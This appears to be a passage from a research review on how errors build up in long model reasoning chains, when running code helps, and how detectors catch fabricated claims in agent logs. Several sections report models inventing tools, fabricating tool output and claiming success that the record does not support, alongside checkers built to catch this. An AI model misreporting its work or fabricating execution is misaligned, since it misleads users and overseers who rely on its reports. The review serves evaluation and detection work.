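Suppose every direct norm is 0.5. An error in step 1 reaches step 2 with a factor of 0.5. It reaches step 3 both directly (0.5) and through step 2 (0.25), for a total factor of 0.75. At step 4 the total is 1.125. The error can therefore grow even though each link shrinks it. If each step depended only on the one before, the factor at step 4 would be 0.125.

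Li and colleagues measured these norms in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned to carry out graph algorithms such as finding shortest paths. Over one to six steps, their bound on the extra error grew along with the error they observed. The bound is much less useful for estimating the size of the error, since it was about 8 times too large for Qwen-1.5B and 100,000 to a million times too large for the other two models. Like other models of gradual drift, the bound also suits program values poorly.

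The proposed training method has two parts. It keeps only a random sample of the reasoning steps in each training example, and rounds the model's weights to between one and four bits during training, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input. Both parts increase the error of each step but reduce amplification by more. Skipping steps reduced the amplification factor by factors of 92 and 181 on two tasks, though some of that reduction is automatic because a shorter chain has fewer routes to add up.

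The paper is inconsistent about the combined effect, giving a reduction of 3 to 8 times in one sentence and 43% in the next. It reports average accuracy gains of 3.5% over seven tasks, and 8.2% on inputs 10% longer than those in training. Calculated from the published results, the gains over the best other method on each task are 2.6 and 3.5 percentage points. The method helps but doesn't remove the dependence on length, since every method scored below 25% on inputs 20% longer than those in training. A model trained to skip steps also states fewer intermediate values, so there are fewer to check against a trace.

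### A fresh context for every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, instead removed almost all of the history. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests that they cite, leading models solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks, which is at most 63 moves.

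Their system calls the model separately for every move. Each call gives gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning OpenAI model, the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system samples several answers and accepts one when it has three more votes than any other, then passes the accepted position to the next call. It also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The run produced all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

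The voting formula shows why a small lead is enough. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, a required lead of $k$ votes gives a correct decision with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If one vote in 1,000 were wrong, a run with a single vote per step would almost never complete the puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would raise the success rate to 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

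Voting helped much less in experiments by Sinha and colleagues. When they took a majority vote at each turn of the running sum with Gemma3-12B, accuracy barely improved. This is probably partly because all the votes came from the same long history. If that history makes one wrong total the most likely answer, adding votes only makes that total more likely to win.

In the Hanoi system, errors were nearly independent. Two test runs on the same 10,000 steps had no wrong step in common. The full run had exceptions, including one step that needed 18 rounds of voting. Long and badly formatted answers caused many of the cases in which the first two votes were both wrong, so discarding such answers mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy suggests.

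Before any voting, the error rate per step also stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. This supports the view that a growing context causes much of the decline elsewhere. But a fresh context removes both the added length and the model's earlier mistakes, so the result doesn't distinguish self-conditioning from the attention account.

Meyerson and colleagues gave the system a strategy in advance and defined what counted as a step. The method also required a short description of the position that contained everything needed for the next call. The right answer had to be more likely than any wrong one at every step, correct answers had to match exactly so that the software could count votes, and errors had to be largely independent. The researchers could also estimate the error rate beforehand, because the correct move is known at every step. Software work seldom meets all these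 conditions. Two correct bug fixes rarely match word for word, and an agent's steps often can't be specified at the start.

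## Experiments that let the model run code

Giving a model a fresh context for every step stops its earlier text from interfering, but the model still has to compute each new state. When the model can run code, it writes the computation once, as a program, and an interpreter (the software that runs the program) computes and tracks the values.

### Why the chain gets shorter

If the five-line program with variables a to d runs a thousand times in a loop, simulating it in prose takes about 5,000 steps, but the loop adds only one line to the code. A model that can run code has to write a few correct lines and copy out the result, however often the loop repeats.

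Extending the constant-error formula $p^t$ (step accuracy $p$ over $t$ steps) shows what this changes. Let $m$ be the chance that the model chooses a correct method. With code, let $w$ be the chance that the program carries out the method correctly and $r$ the chance that the model reports the output correctly. Then

$$P_{\text{prose}} = m\,p^t, \qquad P_{\text{code}} = m\,w\,r .$$

Only the prose formula contains $t$. If $p$ is 99% and $w \times r$ is 90%, prose does better up to about ten steps. At 100 steps, a model with the right method succeeds 37% of the time in prose and still 90% with code. But $m$ appears in both formulas, so running code doesn't help a model that has chosen the wrong method. The advantage also shrinks if the computation doesn't fit into one program, because an agent that has to read each result before deciding what to do next makes as many decisions as before.

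The idea of letting a language model run code dates from 2022 and 2023. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces it to two papers, *Program of Thoughts Prompting* by Wenhu Chen and colleagues and *PAL* by Luyu Gao and colleagues. In both, the model writes its reasoning as a program and an interpreter does the calculation. Later systems let the model read the output, revise the code and run it again.

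### A ready-made solver for the number puzzles

The number-rearranging puzzles show how large the gain can be. On puzzles that need more than 20 swaps, Guo and colleagues measured accuracies of 17% to 42% in prose and 76% to 94% with a tool. Those ranges cover all twelve of their models:

- four general models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro)
- four reasoning models (o3, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking)
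- four open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-72B)

| Model | Prose | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 93.1% |

However, the tool was a finished search program that the models didn't write. It finds an exact solution, so it chose the swaps as well as tracking the list. The comparison therefore combines the benefits of exact tracking and not having to plan, and Guo and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on what delegation can achieve. They found similar gaps on more practical tasks. GPT-4o, for example, went from 24% to 86% on problems about locating bugs across several files. Ordinary software work rarely comes with an exact solver, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a coding agent gains from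 a terminal.

The solver was always right, so the remaining failures, 6% to 24% depending on the model, came from the exchange between model and tool, such as badly formatted requests and miscopied answers. Accuracy with the solver fell from 94% on the shallowest puzzles to 82% on the deepest. If copying longer solutions caused the whole drop, the error rate would be roughly 0.3% per swap, about a tenth of the 3.1% the study measured when models tracked the list themselves.

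### Boolean circuits with and without code

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had models write their own programs. The models' task is to work out a hidden function that takes a row of bits and returns a single bit. The function is a list of terms joined by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of terms are 1. Each term depends on three of twelve data bits and is 1 only if all three are 1. Separate switch bits turn terms on or off in each row. The model gets the first $g$ terms and 32 example rows with their results, and has to name the three data bits in the next term. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

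A smaller version has four data bits, two bits per term, and every term switched on.

| Data bits | Known term (bits 1 and 2) | Known term (bits 2 and 3) | XOR of known terms | Result | Unknown term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unknown term is 1 in the first two rows, so both of its bits must be 1 in both rows, which is true only of bits 1 and 3. All three results are 1, so a model has to compute the known terms to tell the third row from the others. In the full task with 255 known terms, about half are switched on in any row, and a single answer requires evaluating about 4,000 terms.

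The researchers supplied the correct earlier terms every time, so a model's own earlier answers can't explain any decline. Like the running sum, the XOR can be computed in any order, so "depth" here measures how much exact computation an answer needs, not strictly the number of dependent steps.

Koplow and colleagues tested two leading models from 2026 at high reasoning effort.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, code |
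|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more requests to GPT-5.6 Sol at the greatest depth ended in server errors. Counting them as failures lowers its score with code to 88%, still far above the 1% it scored without code. The sample at 15 terms is too small to show where the decline begins, but the difference at 127 and 255 terms is clear.

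Small models showed the same pattern at lower depths. With 31 known terms and no code, two Qwen3 thinking models with 4 and 30 billion parameters performed close to chance. When they could write and run code for up to ten rounds, the larger model was almost always right and the smaller one stayed accurate. Non-thinking versions also improved with code, though their accuracy still fell with depth. The smaller thinking model often needed several rounds to repair its program, while the larger one often needed only one run.

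### Removing the execution but keeping the program

Besides letting a model run programs, access to code may help it organise the problem as it writes them, and each round gives it another chance to revise. To separate these effects, Koplow and colleagues first let the two small thinking models use code to solve a step with 31 known terms. They then left the whole exchange in the context, including the working program and its output, and told the model that it could no longer run anything. The next step had 32 known terms and new example rows. The model could answer and then revise three times.

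Over 500 trials per model, accuracy was between 0% and 0.4%, no better than guessing. The models had a correct program but couldn't work through it without running it, so the gain came from executing the code.

Both models were already near chance at this depth without code, so the program and the revisions could only have helped, but they didn't. The researchers didn't repeat the test with GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, which might carry out a short program correctly. A test at 15 terms, where the leading models still sometimes succeed without code, would show whether writing a program helps on its own.

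### Textbook calculations in AtmosCoder-Bench

Running code makes much less difference on AtmosCoder-Bench, the benchmark in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026). It is built from 13 textbooks on the atmosphere and environment, and its 436 problems ask for 734 quantities, such as the concentration of a pollutant over a city. Every reference answer comes from an executable solution. The researchers checked these answers against the textbook's own where it printed them, and otherwise required models from three developers to agree. An expert also worked through every problem.

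Six model configurations answered every problem three times in code and three times in prose. In the code version, the model wrote a Python function called `solve()`, and the benchmark ran it and graded the returned values. In the prose version, the model did the calculation itself and put its answers in boxes. A problem counted as solved only if every quantity was within 5% of the reference. The model couldn't retry after a wrong number, but if its code didn't run or a boxed answer was missing, it got the error message or a reminder and could try again, up to five attempts in all.

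| Model | Code | Prose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 97.6% | 95.6% | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, reasoning | 91.1% | 90.2% | +0.9 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, reasoning | 88.5% | 85.5% | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.8% | 88.1% | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 81.7% | 83.1% | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 79.4% | 80.3% | −0.9 |

Over a full run, prose used about 1.5 times as many tokens as code. Seven prose answers hit the token limit, all from GPT-5.5 in reasoning mode on the three problems with the longest calculations. These were about 0.5% of the model's 1,308 prose answers, so they account for roughly a quarter of its two-point gap between prose and code. The model solved the same three problems with code, and even the longest, with 11 sub-questions, took fewer than 40 lines of Python.

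Where the prose and code answers differed, the model had often written the right formula in prose and then failed to follow it. One problem asks for the diameter of a particle, but the equation contains a correction that depends on that same diameter, so solving it requires repeated approximation. In one run, GPT-5.5 without reasoning stopped after a single pass and gave 178.7 nanometres instead of 151.6. A program that narrowed the range step by step got 151.5. Another problem requires a minus sign to show the direction of a moisture flow. The minus sign was included in 14 of 18 code answers but only 6 of 18 prose answers, because the models often wrote the signed formula and then reported only the magnitude.

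Running code didn't always prevent sign errors either. Qwen-3.6-27B wrote the correct law in a comment, added that it would "take the magnitude", and left the minus sign out of the next line of its program.

### Where code helps most

The circuits and the textbook problems differ mainly in how much exact work one answer takes, so the same error rate can produce both results. Suppose a model working in prose makes one mistake per 1,000 operations. It gets a textbook calculation with 20 operations wrong about 2% of the time, so perfect execution can add at most about two percentage points. It completes a circuit problem with 4,000 operations without error less than 2% of the time, so perfect execution can add about 98.

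How much running code helps also depends on whether the model has to choose a method. In the circuit task, the method is the same at every depth and only the amount of work grows. In the textbook problems, the model has to recognise which formula applies, and an interpreter can't help with that. *ToolLibGen* (2025), a study of tools that models build for themselves, likewise found that writing programs didn't always beat prose. Tools helped only when they contained knowledge or methods useful for the problem.

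The same split appears within competition mathematics. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write and run code while solving problems. Access to code helped greatly in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but only marginally in geometry, where the difficulty often lies in setting up the right picture. On three competition sets, the trained model averaged 34.4% with about 1,700 tokens per answer, while a model that reasoned at length in prose averaged 44.7% with about 13,800. Because the two models were trained differently, the comparison shows that code can shorten answers but doesn't isolate its effect on accuracy.

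Whether a tool helps also depends on which part of the work it takes over. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models a calculator for school maths problems, and all three did worse than when they reasoned in prose. A calculator handles one operation at a time. The model still has to keep track of intermediate results, choose the next operation and decide when to stop, so the chain is as long as before and each call can introduce another error.

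The distracting text that the researchers added to many of the problems can't be the main cause of the gap, though they saw the gap as a weakness under such conditions. On the original problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% in prose and 75.4% with the calculator, a wider gap than its average over all versions.

They also tried to locate the loss by adding one part of the tool system at a time.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
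|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-call format, but no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Dummy tool with no useful output | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the fall from the second row to the third as the effect of the calling procedure, and the rise to the fourth as the gain from real execution. This is doubtful because a tool that returns nothing useful can mislead a model, so part of the gain may only be the removal of that harm. The net loss between the first and last rows doesn't depend on this interpretation.

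### Wrong formulas and programs that run cleanly

Running a program does not correct a wrong formula in it. In an AtmosCoder-Bench problem about fog, a model has to calculate how far air must rise before water condenses. The non-reasoning Qwen-3.6-27B ignored that the dew point, like the temperature, falls with height, both in prose and in its program. Ran and colleagues conclude that code works better than prose only for models that already have the correct method.

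The researchers tested more directly whether models choose the right method, using 67 "trap" problems. Each changes one condition in an ordinary problem so that the usual method no longer works. Counting only traps whose original version the model could solve, the strongest of nine configurations failed 3% and the weakest failed 36%. Problems that pushed a standard approximation outside its valid range were hardest, with only 42% solved overall. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations gave the exact wrong value the researchers had predicted. The 3% probably understates how often the best models fail, because the researchers included a problem only if a leading model could solve it, and GPT-5.5 had proposed most of the traps.

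Running several models and taking the most common answer wouldn't catch such errors. On one ordinary problem about gravity, 27 of 48 runs gave the same wrong number.

Code running without errors is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Bai and colleagues collected 960 answers to 60 competition problems and recorded whether any code in each answer failed to execute. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

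| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code ran | 209 | 221 | 49% |
| Some code failed | 136 | 394 | 26% |

All the code ran without error in 36.0% of the wrong answers. Flagging every answer with a failed run would therefore catch 64% of the wrong answers, and 74% of the flagged answers would be wrong. That precision is only 10 percentage points above the share of all answers that were wrong, which was also 64%. Code also failed in 39.4% of the right answers, where the error message may have led the model to a useful correction.

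Bai and colleagues suggest that when a wrong program runs without errors, its output can seem trustworthy enough to stop the model from looking further. This is plausible, but the counts show only that clean runs and wrong answers occurred together, not that the clean runs misled the model.

### Correct output, wrong answer

The model also has to use the output correctly. AtmosCoder-Bench does not count errors at this step, because it grades the value the program returns and not what the model writes afterwards. An agent can still make these errors when it reports to a user.

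Zhang and colleagues included a condition in which the tool always returned the correct final answer, whatever calculation the model had requested. GPT-4.1-mini still answered 17.8% of the problems incorrectly, Qwen3-4B 10.8% and Qwen3-32B 6.6%. The rate at which the models misread the tool's output is probably lower, because a model that requested an intermediate result and received the final answer may reasonably keep calculating with it.

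### Calculation in place of proof

Running code can also change how a model argues. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) compared seven models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition problems for which code is useful but not sufficient. With the interpreter, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. o4-mini improved the most, from 45.1% to 64.4%, while GPT-4.1-mini did slightly worse.

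The written solutions got slightly worse on average with code, even though the comparison used only those with correct answers. They omitted 48.8% of the steps in a reference solution, up from 46.2% without code. GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the solution written without code in 52.4% of comparisons. It found fewer arithmetic errors in solutions written with code, but more faults in logic and more unsupported assumptions. The researchers call this "tool-induced myopia". In a typical case, a model runs code to try many values, then presents the smallest result as the minimum without proving that no smaller one exists. The trace doesn't support that claim because it covers only the values the program tried.

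These effects are small, and some of the measures are questionable. A valid solution that takes a different route from the reference also counts as missing steps. For the two models that gained most from code, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the judge preferred the solutions written with code. Solutions with more tool calls looked worse, but models may call tools more often on harder problems. The researchers found the fault in 54.3% of the solutions they reviewed manually, but they had picked the ten most suspicious from each model, so this isn't an estimate of how common the fault is.

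Asking GPT-4.1 to treat code output only as a hint improved its solutions but lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Further training on pairs of better and worse solutions avoided that loss. Accuracy was 27.6%, and the solutions had fewer missing steps. The researchers tried these remedies on only one model.

### Inventing a tool that isn't there

These benefits depend on the model having a suitable tool. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested what models do without one. They wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, such as asking for the current time in a named town. They gave the model either no tool or an irrelevant one, so the right response was to admit that it couldn't help. Another model judged whether it had instead invented a tool or misused the one it had. Making up a tool's output is a form of fabricated execution.

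Training a model to reason before using tools made this much more common. The table gives the failure rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | No tool available | Irrelevant tool available |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Use tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Think, then use tools | 90.2% | 100% |

Training on school maths problems without tools also raised both rates. Yin and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the reasoning step, since the last two rows differ only in whether the training required one. But the model that reasoned first also learned the training task much better. Its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for direct use, so some of the difference may come from how strongly the training taught it to use tools.

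The result also comes from small open-weight models, and it is weaker in newer ones. With no tool available, turning on thinking in Qwen3-32B raised the rate from 5.1% to 8.8%, or from about 15 cases to 26. For Qwen3-8B, the rise from 4.1% to 5.4% is only about four cases and could easily be chance. With an irrelevant tool available, its rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, which is much less likely to be chance. Preference training reduced the inventions but also made the model considerably worse at its tasks. Software that runs the tools can reject calls to nonexistent tools, but it can't stop a model from writing an invented result as ordinary text.

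## Detectors tested on planted and labelled errors

To measure how many false claims a checker catches, researchers need logs whose errors they already know. They can plant errors in correct responses or have people label the errors that agents make on their own. Planting takes little work and gives exact labels, but it tests the checker only on the kinds of error the researchers chose to plant.

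### Tool receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a checker called NabaOS. With NabaOS, the software that carries out the model's tool calls (the runtime) keeps a signed record of each call.

1. The model requests a call and the runtime executes it.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the input and output (short fingerprints that change if the data changes). It also extracts a few facts from the output, such as the sender and subject of an email.
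3. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it can't forge a receipt.
4. The model gets the output and the receipt's ID, and writes its answer. It also labels each factual claim by source, for example as direct tool output or an inference, and names the receipt that supports it.
5. The checker looks up each receipt and compares it with the claim.

Suppose a user asks for messages from Alice. The email search returns three, so the receipt records a count of 3. The model writes "Alice sent you 5 emails" and cites that receipt. The checker finds the receipt, confirms the signature, compares 5 with 3 and flags the claim. If the model had cited a receipt that didn't exist, the lookup would have failed and exposed a fabricated execution. The checker would also flag "Alice sent you nothing", because the recorded count isn't zero.

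Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 for each of six error types.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact, such as a name or price | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
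| Citation of a page the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The checker raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per response. The best of four rival methods, a small classifier based on features of the response, caught 68% of the errors with 10% false alarms. None of the rivals was a language model given both the answer and the tool output, which would have been the most informative comparison.

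The exact rates may not be reliable. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six error types are equally common, so the overall rate should equal their average, which is 87%. It is also unclear why the detector missed 5.8% of the fabricated calls, since looking up a nonexistent ID should fail every time.

A larger problem is that the planted errors match the categories the checker was built for. To plant a fabricated call, Basu inserted a call ID that didn't exist, which is what the checker looks for. A real agent may write "I ran the tests" and cite nothing. The checker then has to recognise that sentence as a claim, relying partly on the model's own labels. Models followed the labelling instructions in 85% to 92% of responses, and the checker treats the rest as having no evidence.

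Two thirds of the test scenarios contained an error, so almost 98% of the alarms were right. If only 2% of responses contained an error, that share would fall to about 32%.

A receipt shows that a tool call happened and what it returned, but not that a conclusion drawn from the result is sound. For a claim such as "Alice seems stressed about the project", the checker confirms only that emails from Alice exist. It also cannot verify that the tool's data was right.

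The tool call itself can also be wrong. In an example from *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a user asks for a flight from London to Paris, but the model searches for flights to Berlin. The tool returns flight BA8472 at $280, and the model presents it as a flight to Paris. The call is real, and the flight number and price match the output. Catching this error requires comparing the call's arguments with the user's request, but Basu's receipts store those arguments only as a hash.

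### Shortcuts in planted errors

Planted errors can also carry traces of the method that produced them. For *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) assembled 48,741 answers that follow a tool call, a little over half of them faulty. Models or scripts planted most of the errors by editing the answer or the tool output. In one type of error, the agent offers to do something it has no tool for. The researchers found that 99% of these examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like". Answer length alone was enough to identify two other types. A detector could therefore have scored well without reading any tool output.

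The researchers rewrote the endings. To remove the length cue, they added clean examples by keeping the same answer and changing the context to make that answer correct.

Even after these repairs, detectors did much better when they had trained on the collection they were tested on. A model with 2 billion parameters marked the faulty passages with an F1 of 79% after such training, but reached at most 47% when it had trained on other collections of errors. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 scored 66% to 68% from instructions alone. Some of the trained model's advantage is legitimate, because training teaches the collection's rules for what counts as a fault. But the model may also have learned to recognize patterns left by the editing process, and a test set made by the same process can't show how much each contributed.

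### Whether detectors read the reasoning

Many detectors have no execution record. They sample several responses to a question and estimate from the text whether the model got it wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors respond to the reasoning or mainly to the final answer. They edited the responses in two ways. FORCE replaces every final answer with the correct one, and REMOVE deletes the lines that state the answer. Both leave the reasoning unchanged, and a response that was originally wrong still counts as wrong. A detector that relies on the reasoning should therefore score about the same under both.

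The researchers ran eight detectors on four sets of problems, using responses from five models. They scored each detector by AUC, the probability that it rates a wrong case as more suspect than a right one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Problems and model | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Object tracking, Gemma-3-27B | 76.2% | 54.7% |
| RACE | Graduate-level science, Gemma-3-27B | 24.3% | 59.0% |
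| NSN | Competition maths, GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 77.4% |
| TRACT | Object tracking, Gemma-3-27B | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| TRACT | Object tracking, Nova Pro | 44.6% | 44.6% |

RACE combines several measures of consistency, including how well the reasoning fits the answer. It scored 24.3%, which means it usually ranked the cases in the wrong order. NSN measures whether the sampled responses agree in meaning, and it fell to chance once all the answers were the same. These results are unsurprising because FORCE removes the disagreement that such detectors measure, but they still show that a good score on ordinary responses is weak evidence that a detector has checked any steps.

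TRACT, the researchers' own detector, counts question marks and hedging words, tracks the length of steps, and measures how much vocabulary the samples share, but it doesn't check the steps either. It removes the answer lines first, so its stability is largely a result of its design. Yet it often beat the more elaborate detectors, which suggests that length and wording provide much of the usable signal in these texts.

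In the object-tracking problems, people swap objects and the model has to work out who ends up with what, which resembles following a variable through a program. TRACT's AUC on these problems ranged from 45% to 84%, depending on which model wrote the responses. A short script could replay the swaps and check every stated position exactly.

### Finding the step where an error began

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses errors that agents made on their own, taken from logs of seven agent systems working on questions with known answers. A run counts as hallucinated if it ends in a plausible but wrong answer. Unlike the trace-based definition, this excludes false statements along the way if the final answer is right. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right.

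Ten annotators labelled 693 runs and found hallucinations in 443. Language models first wrote out a solution from the known answer and suggested where each run had gone wrong, and the annotators checked these suggestions. When an error had come from an earlier step, the annotators traced it back to its source. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on whether a run contained a hallucination in 98.9% of cases, but on which step was responsible in only 77.9%, even though they knew the right answer.

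Finding the responsible step was much harder for the 13 models tested, which received the question and the whole log. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding it in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, and GPT-5 found it in 32.7%. The eight open-weight models averaged 10.9%, barely above the 8.7% expected from guessing.

The five proprietary models averaged 54.9% on reasoning errors but only 11.6% on tool-use errors, such as wrong arguments or missing calls. A rule could often catch these tool-use errors if it had a specification of the right call.

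Ordinary logs would probably be easier to check, because the researchers removed the obvious cases by excluding every run on which four judge models fully agreed. All four judges were among the 13 models tested. The models are from 2025 or earlier.

Accuracy fell with length, from 29.9% for runs of up to five steps to 11.4% for runs of eleven or more, averaged over three models. But longer runs have more steps to choose from, so a random pick is right at most 9% of the time in a run of eleven or more steps, compared with 20% to 33% in a run of three to five. The models' accuracy fell by roughly the same factor as chance did, so these figures don't show that models are worse at checking each step in a longer run. Models also got worse at the simpler task of detecting whether a run contained a hallucination at all. The number of steps to choose from can't explain that decline, but longer runs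 may come from harder tasks.

Showing the model the log one step at a time and stopping at the first error it reports raised average accuracy in locating the step with the error from 24.3% to 36.6%. It also nearly tripled the average input, from about 6,300 tokens to 17,500. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with the whole log.

### Questions about real terminal records

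Models do far better when they are told what to look for. The terminal part of HalluWorld, Liu and colleagues' set of test environments, has 529 questions about 132 recorded sessions in which GPT-4o-mini attempted software tasks. The researchers chose a weak agent because its sessions are long, messy and full of failures. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and answers from the records, and the researchers kept only those it rated as difficult and clearly answerable. Models reply in a fixed format, so a script can grade the replies.

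In one session, an agent runs a script meant to fine-tune a model. The script loads the training data only to count the examples, then saves an adapter (a small set of added weights) without training it. The run finishes and the expected files appear, so an agent could easily report success. One question is whether the saved weights contain updates from the training data, and the correct answer is that the record contradicts this.

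GPT-5.5 answered 94.1% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 61.6%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because reasoning models could write 16,384 tokens and the others only 256. But GPT-5.5 scored 86.4% with reasoning switched off, so reasoning accounts for only a small part of the gap. GPT-5.5 may also have benefited from an answer key written by a closely related model, if the two misread records in similar ways.

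The published rates imply that 24 of GPT-5.5's 31 wrong answers came from the 104 questions that test whether the evidence is sufficient. It got 76.9% of those right, compared with 97% or more in every other category. Across models, error rates on these questions rose with the number of commands the agent had run. A claim checker with this weakness will approve unsupported claims, because it gives definite answers without enough evidence.

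The gap between 94.1% here and 41.1% on AgentHallu partly reflects newer models and different material. The tasks also differ, because a HalluWorld question points to a particular fact, while a model searching an agent's log has to decide which of many statements to suspect.

### Rules and model judges

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compares a rule-based validator with model judges on the same agent runs. The agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools, and the validator can recompute most of their correct outputs. The validator checks which tools ran, with what arguments, what changed as a result, and whether the values in the answer match the correct output.

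Gurram then planted one wrong argument in each agent's first call. For example, the agent asks for the weather in London, the software changes the city to Manchester before the call runs, and the agent receives Manchester's weather. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of answers the validator marked wrong rose from 52.4% without the planted error to 74.5% with it. The share marked wrong by a majority vote of three model judges rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

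The judges didn't see the tool outputs. They compared each answer with a stored reference, which often only described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai". The result shows how little a judge can detect without the trace, so it isn't evidence that judges are bad at reading traces.

The judges were also inconsistent. Gurram found that their agreement with three human annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, depending on the judge and the wording of its prompt, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Like the judges, the annotators had seen only the task descriptions. The validator disagreed with the majority of annotators in 18 cases, and the recomputed tool output supported the validator in 16 of them and the annotators in none.

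Such a validator takes a lot of preparation. Gurram had to write parsers for 38 kinds of request, because the stored list of correct calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks. But simpler rules can be badly wrong. A rule that accepted any answer sharing certain words with the reference gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.4%. The validator gave the same runs 5.6%, mainly because the model had run no tool in 94% of them.

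Another simple rule withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool output. It withheld 62 of GPT-4o-mini's answers, but only 24% of those were wrong, compared with 56% of the model's answers overall. The rule was therefore worse than picking answers at random, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values.

Small classifiers are a middle option. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, has a checker called HaluGate that uses two of them. The first marks words in an answer that the tool output doesn't support, and the second decides whether the output contradicts each marked passage or doesn't mention it. In vLLM's example, a tool returns 1887–1889 as the Eiffel Tower's construction dates and the model answers 1950. The first classifier alone reaches an F1 of only 59%, and vLLM gives no comparable figure for the two together.

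| Checker | What it catches | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu's receipts | Missing calls, wrong counts, false "nothing found" claims | About 12 ms per response | Unsound inferences, misleading paraphrases |
| Gurram's runtime rules | Repeated tool errors, numbers absent from the output | About 7 microseconds per run | Wrong statements without numbers |
| HaluGate | Words that the tool output contradicts or doesn't support | 76 to 162 ms per response | Claims made without any tool output |
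| GPT-4 as judge | Potentially any claim in prose | 2 to 5 seconds and $0.01 to $0.03 per request | Varies with the judge and prompt |

vLLM itself estimated the costs of HaluGate and the GPT-4 judge. A judge's main advantage is that it can apply a definition written in ordinary language. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), for example, prompts its judge model to look for agents that claim success before completing the required steps. FaithDetector also relies on a model.

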